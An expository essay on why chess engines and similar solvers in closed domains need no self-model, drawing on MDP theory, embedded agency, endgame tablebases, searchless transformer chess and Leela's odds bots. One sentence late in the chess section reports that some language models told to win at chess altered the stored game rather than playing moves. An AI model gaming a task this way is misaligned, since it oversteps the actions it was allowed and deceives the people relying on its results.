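# Closed problem domains in which the solver is not part of the problem

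## What it means for a solver to be outside its problem

In a closed problem domain, the task determines what can happen and what counts as a right answer, regardless of who or what works on it. Chess, Go, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), protein structure prediction and formal proof are examples. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and a formal proof is one that a computer can check line by line. The solver is the program that produces the move, assignment, structure or proof. Solvers have reached a high level in all five domains, and they need no representation of themselves to do it. Haggling over a price is different, because the seller responds to how eager the buyer looks. The question is which property of closed domains lets a solver ignore itself.

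In the Saavedra position in chess, White has a king on b6 and a pawn on c6, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d5, and it is White's turn. The position is named after a priest in nineteenth-century Glasgow who found a win where others had seen a draw. White pushes the pawn, walks the king down the board to escape the rook's checks, and on the sixth move promotes the pawn to a rook, because a new queen would let Black force stalemate.

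A complete description of a chess position includes nothing about the program choosing the move, such as its name, speed or reasoning. It lists where the pieces stand, which side is to move, any rights to castle or capture en passant, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the earlier positions that matter for the repetition rule. The side to move comes closest to referring to the program, but it stays the same if a beginner takes over that side.

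### States, actions and the missing term

The problem state is everything that determines what can happen next in the task and what counts as correct. For chess, it is the list above, read together with the rules. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a solver picks an action in each state. π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, has a standard formalism for such tasks: the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the dynamics as a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. Summing over the rewards gives the transition probability:

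P(s′ | s, a)

If s is the Saavedra position and a is the pawn push, then the next position is, with probability 1, the one with the pawn on c7 and Black to move. The formula has terms for a state, an action and a next state, but none for the solver. A program that searches a billion positions before pushing the pawn gets the same next position as one that picks the same move at random.

The solver does enter the theory when the question is how good a state is. Under a policy π, the value of a state is the total reward the solver can expect from there on, and it satisfies the equation

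v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v_π(s′)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The policy and the dynamics stand in it as separate factors. Sutton and Barto's grid example shows how much the policy can matter. On a board of five squares by five, any action on square A earns 10 points and moves the solver to a square on the bottom edge, and each attempt to step off the board costs a point. With γ = 0.9, a solver that moves at random finds A worth only 8.8, less than the 10 points it collects there at once, because it then blunders about near the edge. A solver that walks the four squares straight back collects 10 points every five steps, which makes A worth 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. The transition probabilities are identical in the two cases. And if the question is what the best possible play would earn, a maximum over actions replaces the average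 over π, and the solver's own policy drops out of the value too.

The line between solver and environment is partly a matter of choice, however. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one can treat the same pre-processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that the value function changes accordingly. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's own motors, as part of the environment. The state of their can-collecting robot includes its battery level, since searching on a low battery may strand it. They also allow purely computational actions, such as deciding what to think about. With enough freedom of this kind, one could write nearly any fact about a solver into s or a, and the formula's lack of a term for the solver would mean little. In chess, the rules fix s and a before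 anyone writes a program, which is why the definition of problem state refers to what the task uses.

### Three features the domains share

The most obvious feature these domains share is fixed rules. The dynamics and the standard of correctness stay the same throughout, whatever the solver does. A chess program earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no legal move changes what counts as checkmate. Not every problem meets this condition. Russell observes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the formal model of reinforcement learning assumes a reward signal from outside the environment, and that this assumption fails when a robot shares a room with the human who provides the reward, because the robot can then score better by changing the human.

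The domains also lack feedback from computation, meaning any change that the solver's thinking or its policy causes in the task, beyond the effect of the answer it submits. The Saavedra position is the same after an hour's thought as after a second's. Orseau and Ring note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent inside a world cannot compute anything without affecting that world, and a chess program warms its processor. But such an effect is feedback only if it changes the task. The processor's temperature doesn't change the task because the rules of chess don't depend on it, whereas time spent thinking does once the players have a clock.

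That leaves the absence of other agents who react to the solver. SAT has no such agents, but chess plainly has an opponent, so the feature needs splitting at once. An agent can react to the solver's moves or to its policy, and a chess opponent need only do the former. The mathematics absorbs this easily. For two-player games with alternating moves, Parr (2024), in *Markov Games*, writes one equation for the player who wants a high score and one for the player who wants a low one:

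V_max(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′)]

V_min(s) = min_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_max(s′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The opponent is represented by a minimum instead of a maximum, and P takes the same arguments as before. Black replies to the pawn push because the pawn is now on c7. White's reason for pushing it doesn't affect which replies are legal or good.

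In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a test case in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), two copies of one program each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The twin cannot react to the solver's move, but its behaviour still varies with the solver's policy because it runs the same policy. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has an even more awkward example, in which a mapmaker wants to draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the construction crew can see the map and builds the road to contradict it, so no map can be right.

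For tasks like these, the transition function P(s′ | s, a) is incomplete because it leaves out the policy. A Newcomblike decision process lets both transitions and rewards depend on the policy. These tasks also have feedback from computation as defined above, so the features overlap here.

### Four things that go by the name of self-model

A solver has a self-model if it chooses outputs using a representation of its own computation, later behaviour or effects. People also use the term loosely to cover much more, which causes much of the disagreement over whether a chess program "models itself".

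A marker such as "side to move" names a role in the game. It contains no information about the program playing that role, so it is not a self-model.

A forecast of one's own later actions is a harder case. The pawn push wins only because White will later promote to a rook, so a program that looks ahead has to include White's later moves in its calculation. MIRI makes the general point that long-term plans require a model of how the planner will act. But a search can assume the best move at each turn, which it works out from the position and which is equally good for every solver. Alternatively, it can predict what this particular program will play, mistakes included, and only that kind of forecast is a self-model. A program that always promotes to a queen, for example, ought to count the Saavedra position as a draw for itself. The same distinction applies in the grid example, where square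 A is worth 24.4 to a solver that will walk straight back and 8.8 to one that won't.

A solver may also keep a record of its own effort or likely error, such as how many positions it has examined or how often its preferred move has changed as it searched deeper. This record is a thin self-model because it describes the solver's own computation. A rule for when to stop searching can use it without any representation of the program as an object in the world.

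The richest kind of self-representation describes the solver as a program that can affect other things and be affected by them. Orseau and Ring describe an agent whose code and memory are inside its environment, so it could predict that people will update its source code to give it new sensors. A system that only uses its own actions falls well short of this. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), which studies small neural systems, counts a state variable as self-representation only if the variable improves prediction of what the system itself causes, a linear readout can recover it, and the system maintains it without outside supervision. Its main finding is that a system can use its own action to predict what comes next without encoding that action in readable form. By this standard, a chess program that updates its board after moving uses its own action but does not represent itself.

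### Modelling the environment, the agent or both

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model by what they represent. An environment model takes actions as input and predicts observations. An agent model takes observations as input and predicts the agent's actions. A joint model takes no input and predicts the stream of actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. In chess, the rules supply an environment model, a table of what a given program plays in each position would be an agent model, and a joint model would predict the games that the program and its opponent actually play.

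The three differ substantially from each other and don't combine simply. In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a coin flip, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. An agent that held the bit forever could keep accumulating evidence about it, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. Suppose instead that the environment is coupled to a simple controller with three memory modes, which resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and then resets it again. Three modes are enough to predict what the controller will do, and the joint process has five states.

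The joint model is small because it leaves out everything the controller never does, so it can't be used to find out what a third hold in a row would reveal. This doesn't matter for prediction, but it is a serious problem for choosing a move, because a solver has to know what would follow from the moves it rejects. To find the rook promotion, for example, a chess program must work out what would happen after the queen promotion. It needs the environment model for this, and in chess that model is enough, because the legal continuations don't depend on which move the program tends to prefer.

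### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known picture of a solver outside its problem comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and his task is to find good inputs. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he does not "have to think about himself" and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she is too small to hold a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

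Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, and their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot appear among the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter describe it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as an agent that assumes the environment cannot change its policy.

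Emmy has trouble with even very small decisions. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants the most money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take the five, then the expected value of taking it is 0/0, because it is conditional on an event of probability zero. An agent that reasons by proof does worse. It searches for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten, and takes the five if it finds one. By Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, the agent will find one if it has enough time. It proves that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, so it takes the five. That makes the statement true, because "the agent takes the ten" is now false and a false premise implies anything.

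Predicting one's own actions alongside everything else can also hurt learning, so a careful designer may have reason to leave out a self-model. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that makes such predictions, and they consider an environment in which each percept copies the action before it. On some action sequences, the variant's predictor never becomes reliably certain that the percept will match the action. However, the agent might never choose these adversarial sequences, and a standard normalization of the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments.

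Alexei is outside his problem and also larger than it, since he can hold the entire game in his mind and knows what every input would produce. A chess program is outside its problem too, but far smaller than it. The program has the complete rules, but it can't hold all of chess, and in most positions it can't determine with certainty what follows from those rules. Chess programs still manage without representing themselves as things in the world, which suggests that a solver doesn't have to be larger than its problem to do without such a representation.

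### Necessary, useful or idle

A self-model is necessary for a task if good performance is impossible without it, useful if it improves performance, and idle if it has no effect on performance. These terms classify tasks, so a particular program may have an idle self-model, such as a count of positions searched that only its programmers read, or may lack one that would help it. Similarly, Orseau and Ring define the best agent for an environment purely by the value it achieves. Such an agent deals with self-reference only to the extent that the environment makes doing so worthwhile.

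The verdict depends on the standard of performance. A record of likely errors is no use to a player that makes none, but it may help a program with limited computation decide which moves to search more deeply. So each task needs a stated standard, and each of the four things above needs its own verdict.

The method is to change one feature of a task, keep the rest, and see whether the verdict changes. *From Prediction to Self* uses a comparable method but varies the system instead of the task. It starts from a predictor with no actions and no self-representation, adds components one at a time, and measures how much prediction error falls when a model knows the system's action. If a self-model is of no use in chess but becomes useful once thinking uses up time, then it was of no use partly because computation did not feed back into the problem.

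The features cannot always be separated cleanly. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an opponent who learns makes the environment non-stationary for the solver, so a change in the opponent can look like a change in the rules. In chess, a solver can tell the two apart, because a bishop still moves diagonally however much Black has learned. Even if Black used a copy of White's program in the Saavedra position, White's winning line would still win, because it works against every reply Black has.

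## Chess: the best move depends only on the position

Players and programs record chess positions in a one-line text format called FEN, or Forsyth-Edwards Notation. The Saavedra position, with White to move, looks like this:

`8/8/1KP5/3r4/8/8/8/k7 w - - 0 1`

The long first field lists the eight rows of the board from the top down. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits are numbers of empty squares. For example, "1KP5" is a row with one empty square, the white king, a white pawn and five more empty squares. Five short fields follow.

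| Field | Saavedra position | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | 8/8/1KP5/3r4/8/8/8/k7 | Where every piece stands |
| Side to move | w | Whose turn it is |
| Castling rights | - | Which castling moves are still possible |
| En passant target | - | Whether a pawn that has just advanced two squares is open to capture in passing |
| Half-move clock | 0 | How many turns have gone by since the last capture or pawn move |
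| Move number | 1 | Nothing that affects play |

The half-move clock is included because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The clock can change the right answer. A win that needs thirty more moves before the next capture or pawn move is still a win if the clock is at 0, but a draw if it is at 60.

A FEN string is almost a full problem state, but it leaves out the earlier positions. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and the string doesn't show whether this is the first occurrence or the third. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that chess is not strictly Markov for a program that sees only the FEN string. Adding information about repetitions fixes this, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note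 in *Chessformer*. The history only needs to go back to the last capture or pawn move, because no earlier position can recur.

Like the FEN fields, the game history doesn't refer to the solver. The solver made half the moves in it, but any other player who had reached the same positions would have the same legal moves and claims to a draw.

Information about the player becomes useful when the goal is to predict the move somebody will play rather than to find the best one. Monroe and colleagues trained a network, Maia-3, to predict human moves in fast online games. Given both players' ratings, the current position and the seven before it, the network predicted 57.1 percent of the moves correctly. Adding the seven earlier positions raised its accuracy substantially, even though they hardly ever affect which move is best. People follow plans and have habits, which show in their recent moves.

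### The minimax recursion

Write T(s, a) for the position that follows when a player makes move a in position s. Let V*(s) be the minimax value, meaning the result from s when both sides play perfectly, counted as +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. Then:

V*(s) = the result, if the game is over in s

V*(s) = max_a V*(T(s, a)), if White is to move

V*(s) = min_a V*(T(s, a)), if Black is to move

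These are the equations for alternating games in *Markov Games*, with no chance or discounting and a reward only at the end. If both draw rules apply automatically, every game ends after finitely many moves, so the recursion always reaches a final result and V* has exactly one value for each position.

After five moves of the Saavedra line, White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and White is about to promote. If White makes a queen, Black gives check with the rook on c4. Capturing the rook gives stalemate, because a queen on c4 covers a2, the black king's last free square. If White doesn't capture it, Black takes the queen. White can get at most a draw, so promoting to a queen is worth 0.

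If White promotes to a rook instead, the same check fails. White's rook captures on c4 without covering a2, so Black still has a legal move and is a rook down. White also threatens mate on the a-file. Black's only real defence is to move the rook to a4, and White's king then moves to b3, attacking that rook and threatening mate on c1. Black can't meet both threats, so this promotion is worth +1. The maximum of 0 and +1 is +1, so White should promote to a rook.

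The calculation doesn't require predicting how Black will play. It takes the minimum over all of Black's legal moves, so White is guaranteed at least that result whatever Black does. Black's habits matter only if White wants more than the guaranteed result, for example in a lost position, which is usually the situation in handicap play.

Calculating V* requires no theory of White either, because it takes the maximum over White's moves at each later turn, and that maximum is the same for every solver. But the maximum is useful only to a player who will find the move that achieves it. A perfect player always will, while for any other player V* can depend on later moves that the player would miss.

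Nobody can carry out the recursion from the starting position, so chess programs, or engines, look some way ahead and estimate the rest. Stockfish, an open-source engine, uses alpha-beta search, which skips any branch that cannot change the answer. In the position above, once the search has found that the rook promotion wins, it can discard the queen promotion after finding a single drawing reply, without examining Black's other replies. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, uses a neural network to pick out a few promising continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and that it lost none of their 100 games. The same recursion determines which moves are right for both programs, even though they work very differently.

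### Perfect play by lookup

For positions with few pieces, programmers have worked out the recursion in full and stored the answers in endgame tablebases. They compute the tables backwards from every checkmate. They mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to compute the tables for those positions first.

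The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, including kings, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions. Volunteers took five months to compute the seven-piece set, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. In February 2026, Lichess added part of the eight-piece set. Lichess' *Op1* describes this part as covering positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way on the same file. It takes up 63 tebibytes and contains 1.3 percent of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in actual games.

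The rest may take a long time. In May 2026, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, by the programmer behind the seven-piece Syzygy format, presented a program that can compute eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. It had finished two of the 2,520 tables, and the full set would fill an estimated 1.5 to 2 petabytes.

The new tables include a famous ending from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. On move 66, Black could have drawn only by moving the bishop to h1. According to Lichess, analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the tables now confirm it. Bishop to h1 was already the only drawing move in 1984, even though nobody could have proved it then.

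Most tables also store a distance to some goal, such as checkmate or the next capture. This would be unnecessary with the complete problem state, because if every move keeps V* at +1 and the game has to end, it can only end in a win. But the tables leave out the half-move clock and the history to save space, so a player who merely stayed in "won" positions could make no progress until the fifty-move rule applied. The longest known wins take 549 moves to mate with seven pieces and 584 moves in the pawnless eight-piece endings, as ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points out that the 584-move win exists only if one ignores the fifty-move rule. The seven-piece tables on Lichess therefore store the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move and take the rule into account.

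A program that only looks up entries in a table plays these endings perfectly without any self-model. A table of the whole game would be far too large to build, but it would contain the same kind of entries, so perfect play throughout chess requires no self-model either.

Researchers can also use tablebases to count a strong program's mistakes exactly. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, on 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The best network of May 2021, playing the move it rated highest without search, made 47,586 mistakes, or about one in 435 positions. When it searched 400 simulated continuations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000. A network from the beginning of training,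 also without search, made a mistake in one position in ten.

The Saavedra position belongs to one of these endings, king and pawn against king and rook. In 5.5 million such positions, the strong network made 13,227 mistakes without search and 196 with it.

More search did not always help at once. In one position, moving the king to d3 or d5 won, but Leela chose c3, which only draws. It still chose c3 after thousands of simulations and switched to a winning move at about 12,000. The same two moves were winning throughout the search.

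### Chess without search

In 2024 DeepMind tested how well a program could play chess without search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds a move. This produced 15.3 billion action-values, each an estimate of the chance of winning after making a given move in a given position. Without parallel processing, the work would have taken about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, to predict these values. The largest version had 270 million parameters.

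To choose a move, the program gives the network the FEN string with each legal move in turn and plays the move with the highest predicted value. It doesn't search further ahead or keep a record of its past moves. Memorizing positions would not have been enough for it to play well, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs there. A player rated 200 points above another can expect to score about 76 percent. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. The two groups of opponents rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Humans also tend to resign when they are hopelessly behind, whereas programs play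 on, so the network still has to finish winning the game.

Searchless networks have improved since then. Monroe and colleagues measured a Leela network at 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's network on the same scale. The Leela network chose its move after a single evaluation of the position, using less than a fiftieth of the computation. It reached 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and picked the best. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, then trained the single-evaluation version further on its own games and gained about 17 points, give or take 8. They decline to call such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested them against humans at the slow time controls of classical tournaments. The only reported match outside online play is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing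 Transformer* (2026).

The best engines still search. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an older Leela network scored 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which use a separate scale. That month Stockfish won the main event of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Reckless 59 to 41 (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela has beaten Stockfish in shorter events of the same championship.

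### Won games that the network failed to win

DeepMind's network sometimes failed to win completely winning positions. In one game against a human, a small version of the network, playing White, could force mate in three moves by putting its knight on h6. It put the knight on d6 instead, which forced mate in five. That would have been good enough if the network had carried out the mate in five. But it had no memory of the plan, so on the next move it might start a different win, and then another. The longer this went on, the more chances it had to blunder or drift into a draw.

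Ruoss and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Stockfish normally scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and they converted the score c into a winning percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

They then sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. The top bin starts at 127/128, or about 99.2 percent, and by the formula every advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls into it. Every forced mate also falls into it because they set all of those to 100 percent, so a mate in three and a mate in thirty had the same label during training.

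They addressed this by using Stockfish, the engine whose evaluations the network had been trained on. Whenever the network and Stockfish both rated all of the network's top five moves above 99 percent, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. If a move would repeat a position for the third time, the program reset that move's value to 50 percent. This avoids the immediate draw, but the network still can't detect a draw by repetition several moves ahead.

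Ties of this kind hurt the network because a value of 100 percent estimates what happens if Stockfish plays on, but the network has to finish the game itself. A perfect player with the complete problem state could choose randomly between two winning moves on every turn and still win.

Two quantities make the difference precise. For White:

Q*(s, a) = V*(T(s, a))

Q_π(s, a) = the expected result if White plays a, then follows policy π, against a perfect opponent

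Q* is the value of a move when the continuation is perfect, and Q_π is its value when the solver continues in its own way. Against a perfect opponent Q_π can never exceed Q*, and the gap Q* − Q_π is what the solver's later mistakes will cost. (Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move is not perfect either, so the network's training values only approximate Q*.)

Suppose a solver throws away a win on 2 percent of its moves, and count a thrown-away win as a draw, worth 0. It can choose between a mate in three and a mate in thirty. Q* is 1 for both, so the two moves are equally good in theory. The shorter mate leaves two more moves to get right, so its Q_π is 0.98², or about 0.96. The longer one leaves twenty-nine, so its Q_π is 0.98²⁹, or about 0.56. The shorter mate is therefore much better for this solver.

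Real networks have gaps of this size. Miłosz and colleagues tested the unmodified Leela network on forced mates and required it to keep the mate going at every step. It did so in 99.9 percent of mates in one and 58.0 percent of mates in five, although V* is a win in every case. (A miss doesn't necessarily lose the game, because a slower win may remain.) Results also depend on how a program turns the network's output into a move. In one of their endings, only one of 24 legal moves was mate, and the network gave it a probability of 68.7 percent. A program that plays the most probable move wins immediately, while one that picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities misses the mate almost a third of the time. The right move is the same for both, but reaching this position is worth more to the first.

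Stopping the dithering that Ruoss and colleagues describe didn't require a self-model. Preferring the shorter mate would have been enough, and the length of a mate is a fact about the position. Their remedy also contained no information about the network's own errors. But this reasoning doesn't cover every case, because a solver's mistakes can depend on more than the length of the mate.

Leela's record in the tablebase tests is an example. Without search, the strong network made no mistakes in 20,743 positions with king and queen against king, and 4,011 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions with king and queen against king and rook. If it could either capture the rook and mate slowly or leave the rook on the board and mate a little sooner, a rule that minimizes the distance to mate would favour leaving the rook. A solver that knew its own record would have a good reason to capture the rook,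 because it made no mistakes in the endgame that follows. Such a record is a limited self-model, and here it could improve the choice of move.

A solver can also pick up this information through training, without an explicit record. AlphaZero's network learned to predict the results of games in which AlphaZero chose the moves for both sides. Its values therefore reflect how AlphaZero tends to play from a position, including its mistakes, whereas the values learned by DeepMind's 2024 network reflect how Stockfish would play. Miłosz and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Leela network they started from. It had learned to imitate moves chosen by search, which are only a rough guide to the best moves for a player that doesn't search, so they trained it on games it played without search.

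Their gain of 17 points is small, and they warn that picking the best of many training runs probably inflates it. They also tried training the same network on correct solutions to chess puzzles instead, using positions that did not come from its own games. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but it became about 258 points worse at chess. They blame the mismatch between the positions it trained on and the ones that arise in its own play.

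Choosing moves by Q_π changes the policy, so Q_π has to be recalculated. This does no harm in chess, because against a fixed perfect opponent each round produces a policy at least as good as the last. With unlimited computation, the process ends when Q_π and Q* agree for the moves the solver plays. The solver's own habits affect the calculation only while it still makes mistakes.

The perfect move in chess depends only on the position, but the best move for a fallible solver may also depend on which mistakes it is likely to make later. Both statements assume that the solver can only submit legal moves. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models told to win at chess altered the stored game instead. Whether the problem is closed therefore depends on the interface through which the solver acts, not on the game.

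## Chess with a piece missing: when the opponent must be modelled

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a piece. The rules and the problem state stay the same. At rook odds, White starts without the a1 rook and almost certainly loses against perfect play. If so, the minimax value is −1 after every legal first move, and calculating it exactly would give a program no basis for choosing a sensible move over one that gives away the queen.

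White's only hope is that Black will make mistakes, so the aim becomes the best average result against a fallible opponent. Write ρ(b | s) for the probability that this opponent plays move b in position s. At Black's turns, an average replaces the minimum:

V_ρ(s) = max_a V_ρ(T(s, a)), if White is to move

V_ρ(s) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) V_ρ(T(s, b)), if Black is to move

Suppose White must choose between two losing moves. The first loses to any reasonable reply, and Black finds such a reply 98 percent of the time. The second loses to only one reply, which Black finds 70 percent of the time. If a loss scores −1, a draw scores 0, and White draws whenever Black misses, the moves have expected values of −0.98 and −0.70, although minimax assigns −1 to both.

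Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, complained that minimax programs play the same way against novices and experts. Their own algorithm searches with a model of the opponent. In their experiments, a good model improved play, but an inaccurate one could make it worse. Since 2023, the volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero have built such a model into their engine in three stages.

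### The contempt setting

Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) introduced a setting called contempt, which adjusts these chances to the two players' ratings. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* describes using it to tell Leela that the opponent is, say, 400 points weaker and to ask for the openings that give the best winning chances.

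The first public odds bot, which played without a knight, used ratings of 3300 for itself and 2800 for the human, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023). The 3300 is a self-model because it describes how well the program will play later, though it is only a single number that the developers typed in. Like Q_π in ordinary chess, it helps because a fallible player's prospects depend on its own future mistakes.

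Contempt alone worked badly when more pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that with the bishops gone, the ordinary networks seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there.

### Training against imitated humans

In 2024 the developers began retraining Leela's networks for odds play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training games, in which Leela, with contempt enabled, played a knight down against an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network then beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

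Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who tunes the LeelaOddsBots and runs them on home computers. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he puts the number of games used for each network at between 100,000 and 500,000. The networks that imitated human players included early versions of Maia, which predicts human moves. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. A search can use it to look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

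*Otter* (2026) presents a more recent network that imitates human players, and finds that the network predicts too few blunders. The paper describes this as a limitation of all earlier models of human chess. Blunders are rare, so they carry little weight in training.

### Search-contempt

The retrained networks still had a problem, which came from the search. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations, one visit at a time. At each position on the way down, it follows the move with the highest value of

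Q(s, a) + c · f(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation so far after that move, from the moving player's point of view. N is the number of visits, f is the network's initial probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had few visits. As visits accumulate, Q outweighs the second term and the search concentrates on the best moves for both players.

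In odds chess this concentration is harmful. The longer the search runs, the better the imaginary opponent plays, until it finds the answer to every trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent and tested a remedy:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
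| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Search-contempt uses the ordinary rule at the program's own turns. At the opponent's turns, it uses that rule only until a position has had a set number of visits. After that, it freezes each reply's share of the visits and picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

Suppose the limit is 40 visits, and Black can either capture a pawn, which loses, or retreat, which wins. If Black captures in 30 of the first 40 visits and retreats in the other 10, the search will have Black capture three times out of four in this position from then on. Those shares stay fixed even if thousands more visits improve White's reply to the capture. The program uses them as its estimate of ρ.

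According to Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), the limit for queen odds was 40 in April 2025. Joshi reports that the method added about 150 Elo points against humans online. But Kaufman suspects that the low limit causes the bot's occasional one-move blunders, since a search that assumes a weak opponent can miss an obvious reply. Joshi's paper gives an example from an experiment in which the program played itself with a limit of five visits. In a balanced position, it pushed a pawn to d6 because the result looked slightly favourable after five visits, but the move was losing, worth −0.82 on a scale from −1 to +1.

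The developers have since mixed some ordinary search back in at the opponent's turns to prevent such blunders. Mcgowan says the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops setting traps.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at the Jerusalem Club to play Leela's odds bots over the internet. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results at rook odds. A player's performance rating is the rating that would match their score against the opponents they faced.

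| Opponents | Games | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

A rating of 2300 is required for the title of FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because most of the rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23 and young players are often better than their ratings. Nobody won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90.

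Leela performed better against the stronger players, which the project attributes to the bot's fixed assumption about its opponents. The bot plays as if the human were strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela's expected score against that assumed opponent might drop to 0.4. A draw is worth 0.5, so the bot repeats moves to get one. If the real opponent is 200 points weaker than assumed, the usual Elo formula gives Leela an expected score of about 0.68 from the same position, so the draw loses 0.18 of a point. Weaker players gladly accept the repetition, while stronger ones tend to play on.

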